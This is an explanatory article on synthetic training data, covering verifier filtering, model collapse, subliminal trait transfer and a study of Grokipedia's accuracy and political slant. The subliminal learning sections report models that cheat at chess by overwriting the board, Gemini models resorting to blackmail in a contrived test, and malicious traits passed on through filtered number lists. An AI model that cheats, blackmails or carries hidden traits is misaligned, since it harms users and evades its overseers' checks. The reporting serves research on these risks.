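In their mathematical model, a generator labels examples as one of two kinds and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. A student that trains on an unlimited supply of the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if

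p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If p is above that limit, the student learns the opposite of the truth. p is below the limit when right labels outnumber wrong ones among the examples the verifier keeps. The verifier in the earlier worked example kept 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which puts the limit at about 83%. With that verifier, a student in this model could learn perfectly from a generator that is wrong 80% of the time.

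The theorem doesn't apply to a corpus of facts. It covers simple linear classifiers and idealised data, and it assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. Most importantly, every example in its setting is evidence about the same rule, so a majority of right labels is enough to teach that rule. An encyclopedia contains millions of separate facts, so even a large majority of true claims about other climbers would not correct an error about Hillary's nationality.

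The experiments are closer to practice. In the first, a small model was trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers used throughout physics and engineering. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own ratings often failed to pick out a good answer it had produced.

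Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the generator's answers. A student trained on ten million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from, did worse than the generator. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. With ten million examples, the student still beat the generator when the verifier passed every right answer but also let through up to roughly half of the wrong ones.

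In the second experiment, Llama-2, an older Meta model, was trained on an eighth of a set of 307,000 human-written summaries of news articles and then generated its own. Summaries were scored by how many words they shared with the human ones. When the verifier could consult the human summaries and kept the best eighth of the generated ones, a student trained on those outscored a model trained on all the human summaries. When the newer Llama-3 chose the summaries it rated most predictable, the student did about as well as with a random selection, even though Llama-3 was the better summariser. Llama-2's own choices worked better than Llama-3's.

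Feng and colleagues attribute the success of Llama-2's own choices of summaries to the articles it summarised, most of which it had not trained on. The articles provided new information, although the model's judgment of the summaries did not. In the eigenvalue experiment, the random matrices provided no such information, and the model's own choices did not help.

### Where repeated checking leads

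These experiments involve one round of checking. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it and the model retrains on what is left.

They analyse linear regression, the straight-line model from the previous section. The verifier has its own version of the formula, which may be somewhat wrong, and it accepts a data point that lies close enough to what its formula predicts. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the student's formula and the verifier's is at most

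ρ<sup>2k</sup> × (the same distance at the start) + noise,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise dies away if the set of accepted examples keeps growing. The student therefore ends up with the verifier's formula, whether or not it is the true one. A stricter verifier gets the student there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

Invented numbers show how this can look like success at first. Suppose Everest is 8,849 metres high, the verifier believes it is 8,845, and a student that starts with 8,852 closes half the gap to the verifier in each round:

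| Round | Student's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,852 m | 3 m |
| 1 | 8,848.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 8,846.75 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 8,845.9 m | 3.1 m |
| Eventually | 8,845 m | 4 m |

A developer who measured accuracy after the first round would conclude that the method worked very well, but by the third round the student would be less accurate than before any retraining. If the student had started at 8,830 metres, every round would have helped, but the improvement would have stalled four metres short of the truth. The student reaches the right answer only if the verifier has no bias.

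Yi and colleagues saw the predicted drift in a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier. They also tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The generator started with 500 real images, while the strongest verifier had trained on 60,000. The verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the images generated for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. With verifiers that had seen fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed.

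Their third test used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news over 15 rounds. The verifier ranked the summaries by comparing them with human-written ones and kept the top eighth. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while without filtering they stayed near the starting point. This is good evidence that filtering produces early gains followed by a plateau, but the scores measure overlap with a reference summary rather than factual accuracy. Nobody has run the experiment on an encyclopedia and counted the false claims after each round.

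A verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, consider a verifier that accepts any answer within a fixed tolerance of the truth. If the tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the generated answers, each round of retraining the whole model shrinks the initial error by a constant factor. But a stricter verifier accepts fewer examples, and when developers retrain only part of the model, as they often do to save money, too small a tolerance can raise the error again.

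They also found that some randomness in the answers helps. If a model always gives nearly the same answer, a strict verifier accepts mostly the cases the model already gets right, leaving little to learn from. In a corpus of facts, such a verifier could pass claims about Hillary and reject most of what the generator wrote about minor climbers. The residual error rate would be low, but the student would learn little that the generator didn't already know.

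### Can a model check its own work?

An outside verifier is expensive, but Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that a generator can check its own output well enough to avoid collapse. They show that repeated training on model output makes errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. They then prove limits on the error for finite amounts of data when the model filters its outputs using only its own confidence. These limits hold even if all the training data is synthetic, and the paper sets out conditions under which a language model can stay stable.

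This kind of filtering works only if the model's confidence is generally higher for its right outputs than for its wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the filter would delete text at random. Limiting errors also doesn't guarantee improvement. A model could remain stable for a hundred rounds while still producing the false claim that Hillary was Australian.

A test on larger language models gives little support for self-checking. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, write a billion tokens without any prompt. They then continued its training on that text and repeated the process twice. Its average on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6. The largest drop, from 29.0 to 26.0, was on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. A 13-billion-parameter version also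 declined.

For one round, they sorted the text by how predictable the model itself found it, which is close to sorting by confidence, and trained on one third at a time:

| Training text for one round | Average | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 29.0 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Most predictable third | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Middle third | 59.9 | 28.1 |
| Least predictable third | 59.5 | 27.8 |
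| Real text from a curated collection | 60.6 | 29.3 |

Filtering may have prevented some of the damage to the average, which would be consistent with Fu and colleagues' theorem, but the differences are small and filtering brought no gain. The model's factual knowledge declined whichever third it trained on. Nakamura and colleagues also found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the benchmark scores, so the decline doesn't seem to come mainly from a loss of variety. They suspect that successful "self-improvement" elsewhere comes from information that people build into the process through carefully designed prompts and filters.

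Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a small neural network to select data so that errors would shrink from round to round. The filter then works automatically, so it can be easy to overlook the information it got from examples that a person or another program had already labelled good or bad.

### What a verifier has to know

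Most of these results make sense if a verifier helps to the extent that it adds information the generator lacks. In Feng and colleagues' notation, p is the probability that a generated claim is wrong, and the verifier accepts a fraction φ of true claims and ψ of false ones. The odds that a claim is right are (1 − p)/p before checking, and acceptance multiplies them by φ/ψ. A verifier that keeps 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones multiplies the odds by 4.75.

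If the generator grades its own text, it will probably accept its claim that Hillary was Australian, because the claim matches what it learned. If it keeps 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.06. It can still catch slips, such as a date that contradicts one in the previous paragraph. Self-checking can also help with problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as factorisation, where multiplying two numbers to confirm the answer is much less work than finding the factors.

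Llama-3's poor performance is harder to explain this way, since it was a better summariser than the generator and presumably had something to add. But it selected summaries by how predictable they were, and predictable sentences aren't necessarily accurate, so the method may have made little use of Llama-3's knowledge. A developer can't assume that a stronger model will be a good verifier without measuring how many of the particular generator's mistakes it catches.

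The difference between verifiers grows over many rounds. Assume that a corpus starts with 5% of its claims false, the generator makes 1% of true claims false in each round, and the verifier catches 80% of all false claims, which someone then repairs correctly. The outcome depends on whether the verifier misses different claims each time:

| Share of claims false | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
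|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent from round to round | 1.2% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Misses the same claims every time | 1.2% | 3.0% | 10.4% |

If a verifier's misses are independent, a false claim that gets through once will probably be caught in the next round. A verifier with a fixed blind spot passes the same false claims every time, and each round adds a few more. Both verifiers would get the same score on a one-round test. Real verifiers fall somewhere between the two, but a model that checks its own text, or text from a close relative, is likely to be closer to the second row.

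A proof checker is about as far from this as a verifier can be, because a generator's mistaken belief that a theorem holds doesn't affect whether the proof passes. In Yi and colleagues' terms, it has almost no bias, and a model can train on accepted proofs for many rounds without drifting towards anyone's opinion. Experiments can check claims about the physical world in a similar way, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on what the generator expected. Instruments can have their own biases, but comparing them with other instruments can reveal those biases.

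If Grok graded its own rewriting, as Musk's plan implies, retraining on the result would tend to reinforce in later versions what Grok had already learned, except where it used sources that were not in its training data. For history and biography, those sources might be a birth register or an expedition diary.

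## What else does a student inherit from the model that wrote its data?

Even if a verifier removed every false sentence from a corpus, a student trained on the rest could still pick up the generator's prejudices. The student learns the generator's choices of subject, emphasis and wording along with its claims, and some of what it learns has no visible connection to the text.

### A love of cats, passed on through numbers

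In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the best-known case, in which the researchers trained a model to like owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also said its favourite animal was an owl.

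Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with cats:

1. The generator, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, gets a standing instruction that it loves cats.
2. It receives prompts that contain a few three-digit numbers and ask for up to ten more.
3. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
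4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it names a cat.

The result depended heavily on the training method. With 25,800 lists, a student that could adjust all its weights named a cat 3% of the time. A student that kept its original weights frozen and trained only a very small add-on, called an adapter, did so 87% of the time. In these experiments, limiting how far a model could change made it more susceptible, although one might expect such a limit to protect it.

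Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded a few months earlier, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect was an artifact of training with adapters, because it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues found that when they trained all of a student's weights on 500,000 different lists, the student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not produce the same result. This is a concern for anyone planning a corpus of trillions of tokens, which would contain plenty of different examples.

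The effect can still be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named a wolf in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none.

Cloud and colleagues also used generators that gave malicious answers. Students trained on numbers from these generators became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtering may have missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

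### Why would numbers carry a preference?

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it, if the generator and student start with the same weights, training on the generator's outputs moves the student, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the generator.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let v be the change in weights that made the generator like owls. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on number prompts. The generator's outputs then differ from the original model's by Jv. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by

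ηJ<sup>T</sup>Jv,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and v is η|Jv|², which can't be negative whatever the prompts are about.

Suppose a model has just two weights, and liking owls means raising both by 1. If the output on number prompts is twice the first weight plus the second, the generator's output rises by 3. A step with η = 0.1 then raises the student's weights by 0.6 and 0.3. If the second weight controls answers about animals, the student has gone 30% of the way to liking owls without training on any text about them. If the output is instead twice the first weight minus the second, the step changes the weights by +0.2 and −0.1, so the student likes owls slightly less than before. The overlap is still positive. Under the theorem, the student moves towards the generator overall, but it need not acquire any particular trait.

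Not every trait transfers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. A student trained on the output learns a similar vector. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector directly nor training on the number lists changed the model's favourite animal.

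More complicated traits can get through too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests. They removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, more than the best steering vector they found could achieve. In another experiment, the generator tended to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board. After training on its number lists, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The letter-counting experiment used only text, but the chess students also learned from the generator's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which a written corpus doesn't contain.

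### Does the student have to start as a copy?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the generator and student came from the same starting model. Tang and colleagues have since shown that it can occur without a shared starting model. They tested small models that differed in initial weights, training data order, or both, and counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every control student. When generator and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both initial weights and data order differed, 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points, though a few gained far more, up to 61.1 points.

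They also found that part of the signal can lie in how often the generator used each number. When they replaced its lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies, the new lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another.

All these studies further trained existing language models, usually on narrow data. None pretrained a model from random weights on a large mixed corpus. Subliminal learning would probably be weak in that case, because the student wouldn't be a copy of its generator. Subliminal learning is a more serious concern for a company that continues training one version of its model on text from another version, which is one way to carry out Musk's plan for Grok.

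### Censorship that survives filtering

Ordinary prose can carry traits between unrelated models much more strongly than lists of numbers do. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) tested this with Chinese political censorship. The generator was a Qwen model from Alibaba that denied about 44% of the documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student was a small Llama model from Meta that denied about 1%.

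Conmy trained the student on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts. A classifier found only four that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them. The student still denied about 35% of the facts. A fact-checker would have had almost nothing to check on the subject where the student became least reliable.

Changing the generator for a small part of the data made a large difference. Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the 20,000, with answers from one of two models:

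| Training text | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | About 1% |
| Qwen's general answers, without the sensitive ones | About 35% |
| Qwen's general answers, plus its answers about China | 48% |
| Qwen's general answers, plus a more honest Google model's answers about China | About 5% |

This is an informal experiment with one small student, and it tests censorship rather than a left-wing or right-wing slant. Nobody checked whether all of Qwen's general answers were true. Conmy notes that other political material among those answers may explain the result, in which case a broader filter might have worked.

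Still, other traits have behaved in much the same way. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines two odd habits of Gemini models, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. A student picked up both habits when trained on Gemini's answers to 10,000 prompts, but not when trained on other models' answers to the same prompts. Deleting the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the student's doubt about the year. Keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with another model's removed it.

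Conmy got a similar result for blackmail with an Nvidia model as the student. The student blackmailed in 25.8% of trials after training on a Google model's answers, and in 26.2% when the training text left out all the role-playing prompts. The rate fell to 8.7% when another model's answers to those prompts replaced the Google model's. After a deletion, the student apparently generalises from the rest of the generator's text, whereas a replacement gives it a different example to follow. So a developer who finds a slant in a corpus may do better to rewrite the slanted passages than to cut them.

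### Nurses, attorneys and rappers

A bias can also grow over several rounds of training on generated text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations. They then had it write new biographies and train on its own text for five rounds.

To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each occupation, they compared its accuracy for men and for women. They combined the 28 differences into a single gap, giving extra weight to large differences. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in the original model and 13.2 after training on the human biographies.

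The model generated biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by writing a new one after seeing three examples. The researchers also varied whether the same model kept training from round to round or each round started again from an earlier model.

| Source of the biographies | Model in each round | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
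| People | Same | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continued from real openings | Same | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued from real openings | Restarted | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from three examples | Same | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Written from three examples | Restarted | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in every version with generated text, and stayed between about 11 and 13 with human text. In one case it later shrank, but by the last round that model had become worse at recognising occupations overall, and its score on a general knowledge test had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

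Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias increases before models deteriorate in other ways. The first round supports this, because the gap rose to 15.8 while the knowledge score barely moved (second row of the table). After that, both got worse together. The knowledge score also fell from 42.1% to 34.6% when the training text was only human biographies, so repeated training on such narrow text causes much of the general decline.

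The results for single occupations are uneven. In the same version of the experiment, the model started out 8.8 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones and ended 42.8 points better. Its advantage for male attorneys over female ones grew from 20.5 points to 49. But its advantage for male rappers shrank from 15.3 points to 5.3, and the difference for physicians jumped from 5.1 to 43.7 in one round, then fell to 11.8. Swings like that suggest a lot of noise, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the figure for any one occupation.

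These biographies were partly invented, but a corpus of true ones could have the same fault. Suppose the sources cover 90 female nurses and 10 male ones, and the generator writes about the 50 who seem most typical, all of them women. Even if every biography were accurate, a student would learn that nurses are women.

### When developers share a generator

A generator's slant matters more if many developers use that generator. According to Google DeepMind, the answers used to tune Olmo 3, an open model, came from just two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A supplier such as DatologyAI could likewise pass one generator's habits on to all its clients. If those generators all wrote that George Mallory probably failed to reach the summit of Everest, a user who asked five companies' chatbots might get the same answer from each and mistake the answers for independent opinions.

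Developers also train on each other's output when they collect text from the web. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, by Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), works out the consequences for linear regression. Each developer starts with public data that everyone shares and private data of its own. In each round, all the models add text to a common pool, and every developer retrains on its original data plus a sample from the pool.

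In the simplest case of their formulas, each model ends up with a weighted average of its own original estimate and the mean estimate across all models. Suppose two models estimate the share of Everest deaths due to avalanches at 30% and 50% (both numbers are invented). If 80% of each developer's training data comes from the pool, the estimates will on average move to 38% and 42% and stay there.

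If the true share is 40%, both models have improved, from 10 points off to 2. If it is 30%, the first model was right and is now 8 points off, while the second has improved from 20 points off to 12. In both cases the disagreement between them has shrunk from 20 points to 4. Someone who compares models to find mistakes would have noticed the original disagreement but might well overlook the one that remains. The tests of verifiers showed that models already share many of their errors, and this convergence would add more.

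Still, when a developer's own data can't teach its model a subject, the model may learn it from text written by models that had better data, without seeing that data. Vu and colleagues prove that under some conditions this removes every model's systematic error. In their experiments, language models picked up ideas missing from their own data and also came to perform more alike.

### What can fact-checking detect?

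Checking claims one at a time catches only those inherited traits that appear in the corpus as false statements.

| Problem | Would checking each claim reveal it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| The text denies a documented event | Yes, if the checker finds good evidence | Asking several generators the same question |
| Number lists or ordinary answers pass on a hidden trait | No | Testing students trained on the text |
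| True biographies leave out male nurses | No | Counting who appears, and comparing with real records |
| Several developers' corpora contain the same error | Yes, but a verifier that shares the error may pass it | Records that no model wrote |
| All the corpora take one side of an open dispute | Only if they state it as settled and the checker notices | Comparing them with the range of expert opinion |

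Developers can reduce most of these problems. They can test a generator for known biases before choosing it, though testing in one language may not be enough. Conmy found that MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest about China in English but censored far more in Chinese.

They can also mix generators. When Google DeepMind randomly replaced a growing share of Gemini's answers with other models' answers, students' doubts about the date declined roughly in proportion. Blackmail was harder to reduce this way, because using Gemini's answers for a particular set of 89 prompts out of 10,000 was enough to increase it.

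Training on the human biographies also widened the gap between men and women, so human text isn't a neutral alternative. With a generator, a developer can at least rerun the same prompts with different instructions and compare the results, which is hard to do with human text from the web. Inheritance can also be useful, as it was for the student that got better at counting letters.

The most direct test is to train a student on a sample of the corpus and look for unwanted traits. Feng and colleagues recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, since many of their students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the generator's favourite in other answers. A developer should also test for related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire related preferences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces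 in Activation Differences* (2025) avoids the need to guess what to ask by comparing a model's internal activity on random text before and after training. Adding the difference back to the model makes it produce text similar to what it trained on. A broad corpus would probably leave fainter traces than the narrow datasets in that study.

A small trial can also be falsely reassuring. In the experiments with cats, a developer who trained all of a student's weights and tested only the smaller dataset would have wrongly approved the larger one.

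## What did Grokipedia show?

Grokipedia is the closest thing to a public test of having a model rewrite human knowledge for accuracy, but it is a website, released without a model trained on it that others could examine. There is no public evidence that SpaceXAI, which was called xAI when it launched Grokipedia, has trained any version of Grok on a corpus rewritten throughout for accuracy. Grokipedia is also tiny for a pretraining corpus. If each of its roughly six million articles had 6,500 words, it would contain about 52 billion tokens, or about a third of one per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

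Grokipedia tests the first half of Musk's plan. A model revised text written by people to correct what it had flagged as errors, and anyone can compare the published version with the original.

### How Grok wrote it

Four days after the launch, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grok was to research the rest of the public internet, fix Wikipedia's mistakes and add much more context, as Tuquero reported in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Articles carry the caption "fact-checked by Grok" and, according to EDMO, a European group that monitors disinformation, the number of weeks since the check. xAI disclosed no methodology beyond this, which *LLMpedia* criticizes, so outsiders have had to infer what Grok did from the articles themselves.

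Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of them over the next three days and compared them with Wikipedia. Triedman also works part time for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but did this study independently. The articles covered about an eighth as many subjects as the English Wikipedia, but those subjects drew 69% of the English Wikipedia's page views that month.

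To measure how much Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, researchers split every article into overlapping pieces of 250 tokens and used software to score how close in meaning the two sites' pieces were, with 1 for a complete match. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice saying that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these averaged 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of them were copies too. For example, the entry on an Indian power station had no notice but repeated Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

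Grok concentrated its rewriting on the articles that needed it least. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, those a Wikipedia quality model rated highest were far more likely to lack the notice that marks text adapted from Wikipedia, while short, rough articles were mostly adapted copies. Among articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% overall. Rewriting tends to help poor text and harm good text, so this was a poor choice for accuracy. It makes more sense if the main aim was to treat contested subjects differently from Wikipedia.

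Version 0.2 replaced Grokipedia's launch version around 20 November, and the site had passed six million articles by mid-January 2026. In the new version, articles on 1,394 politicians averaged about 6,500 words, down from 15,500, so findings about the launch version may not all apply to later ones.

### What happened to the sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited nearly twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but chose them less carefully. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 sites whose reliability they have often argued about, and the comparison uses their ratings:

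| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for subjects where Grokipedia has no Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Wikipedia was bound to do well by its own standards, but ratings by outside researchers gave a similar result. Sites of very low credibility made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. They included the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, cited 42 times, and the conspiracy site InfoWars, cited 34 times. Wikipedia cited neither. Both sets of ratings leave out most of the sources that the two encyclopedias use.

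Comparisons of academic sourcing in Grokipedia and Wikipedia give different results depending on how citations are counted. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sources and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted all the citations in its sample by type and found that Grokipedia cited proportionally less scholarship and journalism than Wikipedia. In a set of 200 core topics collected in September 2026, Grokipedia had the lower academic share in 88% of the article pairs. Sorting all citations is the better guide for important articles, because a ranking of the most-cited sites leaves out thousands of less-cited ones.

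Grokipedia also cited Grok itself. The launch version contained 1,050 links to conversations between X users and the Grok chatbot. One is cited for a sentence about how Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, handled a food contamination scandal. In that conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok's reply ended with a note that some of the dirt was solid and some speculative. Grokipedia gave the claim a citation number like any other fact, so a reader, or a program that counts sources, would treat it as supported even though the source was only an earlier answer from the same family of models.

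### How accurate are the articles?

Tuquero found that articles were often almost identical to Wikipedia's and that the problems were mainly in what Grok had added or removed. Grokipedia's "Monday" article was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had dropped all 22 of its references. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok added that her father had died in May 2021 and cited a list of indie rock songs published in 2017. The claim may well be true, but a list from 2017 can't support a claim about a death in 2021, and a program that only compared dates would have caught the mismatch.

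PolitiFact then had to correct its own article, which had wrongly faulted Grokipedia's account of when the Nobel Prize in Physics is presented.

The most careful check of a single Grokipedia article comes from Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, now teaches journalism at Duke University, and read the entry about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he reports that the entry ran to 5,600 words and contained 32 errors, or one every 175 words. Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors. At Grokipedia's rate, it would have had four. Part of the difference may be that a short article keeps to well-known facts. If so, Grok's policy of adding more detail is itself a source of error.

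Only seven of the 32 were hallucinations in Adair's sense, details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. The other 25 would need different remedies. Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, used fact-checks of Grokipedia to argue that people should stop assuming every AI error is a hallucination. Sanger's *Grokipedia* traced several mistakes in another entry to bad sources that Grok had relied on. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia but later became a critic of it, so he had no obvious reason to be harsh on its rival.

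Grokipedia also has a second article on Bill Adair, which gives the journalist a 19-year career in minor league baseball and a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox. Grok had combined him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. As with the two George Mallorys, a search on the name could find good evidence for both the baseball career and the Pulitzer Prize, so a verifier that checks claims one at a time might pass every claim in an article that merges two people.

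Grok seems more likely to invent things when it is generating criticism. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), New York Times reporter Charlie Savage found that Grok got the basic facts of his career right but made up articles and episodes to criticise him from a conservative point of view. Grok removed most of the inventions after a pseudonymous reader asked for changes, as Savage reports in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026). Grok may be able to identify its errors once somebody points them out, or it may accept a persuasive argument whether or not it is correct, in which case a politician could get an accurate criticism removed the same way.

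These checks cover a handful of articles, mostly ones that interested the checker. *LLMpedia* made a broader comparison, using 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. A language model wrote its articles from memory, without web access, and they scored as more factual than Grokipedia's while resembling Wikipedia about half as closely. This is a poor result for Grokipedia, which could consult sources. However, an automatic judge checked at most ten claims per article, partly against Wikipedia, so it could have marked Grok's valid corrections of Wikipedia as errors.

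### Does it lean to the right?

It usually does on US politicians, though in a more complicated way than Musk's critics expected. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) took biographies from both encyclopedias and used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

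In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies of US politicians leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and practically zero for Democrats. Across all 98,013 biographies matched between the two encyclopedias, most of them not of US politicians, the average shift was only 0.002. The pattern for politicians was still there in November, in a sample expanded to 1,614.

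For 1,022 of these politicians, they also had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The shift is roughly

0.067 + 0.227 × score.

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, which is that of a moderately liberal Democrat. A Republican at +0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. So Grokipedia exaggerates differences on both sides, with an additional shift to the right. The 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily moved about as much as other Republicans in comparable races, though that is a small sample.

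This can happen without any false statement. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion law in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and those words alone move the classifier from near certainty that the author isn't a conservative to near certainty that the author is one. But as Koch and Posztos acknowledge, the classifier can't separate taking a side from describing someone else's position, so part of the shift may just come from Grokipedia saying more about what politicians believe.

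In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%, but all four models rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap. If xAI had asked Grok to grade the articles for neutrality before publishing them, it would probably have had some warning of the bias.

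Grokipedia's sources differed less from Wikipedia's than its biographies did. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared nearly 18,000 pairs of heavily edited articles in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*. According to a review of that study in *Art museums on Wikidata; comparing three comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia* (Makowska and Bayer, 2026), the news outlets Grokipedia cites are on average slightly to the right of Wikipedia's but still left of centre. The shift to the right was much larger in articles on religion and history.

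### What Grokipedia did well

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some support. Vlahos and colleagues found Wikipedia more favourable to socially liberal politicians, and they cite earlier work in which its articles tended to associate right-of-centre figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. Adair called Grok's prose turgid and said he would give it a D, but he thought Grok could help improve Wikipedia. Wikipedia's article about him was accurate, but it focused on trivial events, played down bigger ones and contained no criticism of his work. Grok had found details in obscure parts of the web and could add balance to articles that lacked it.

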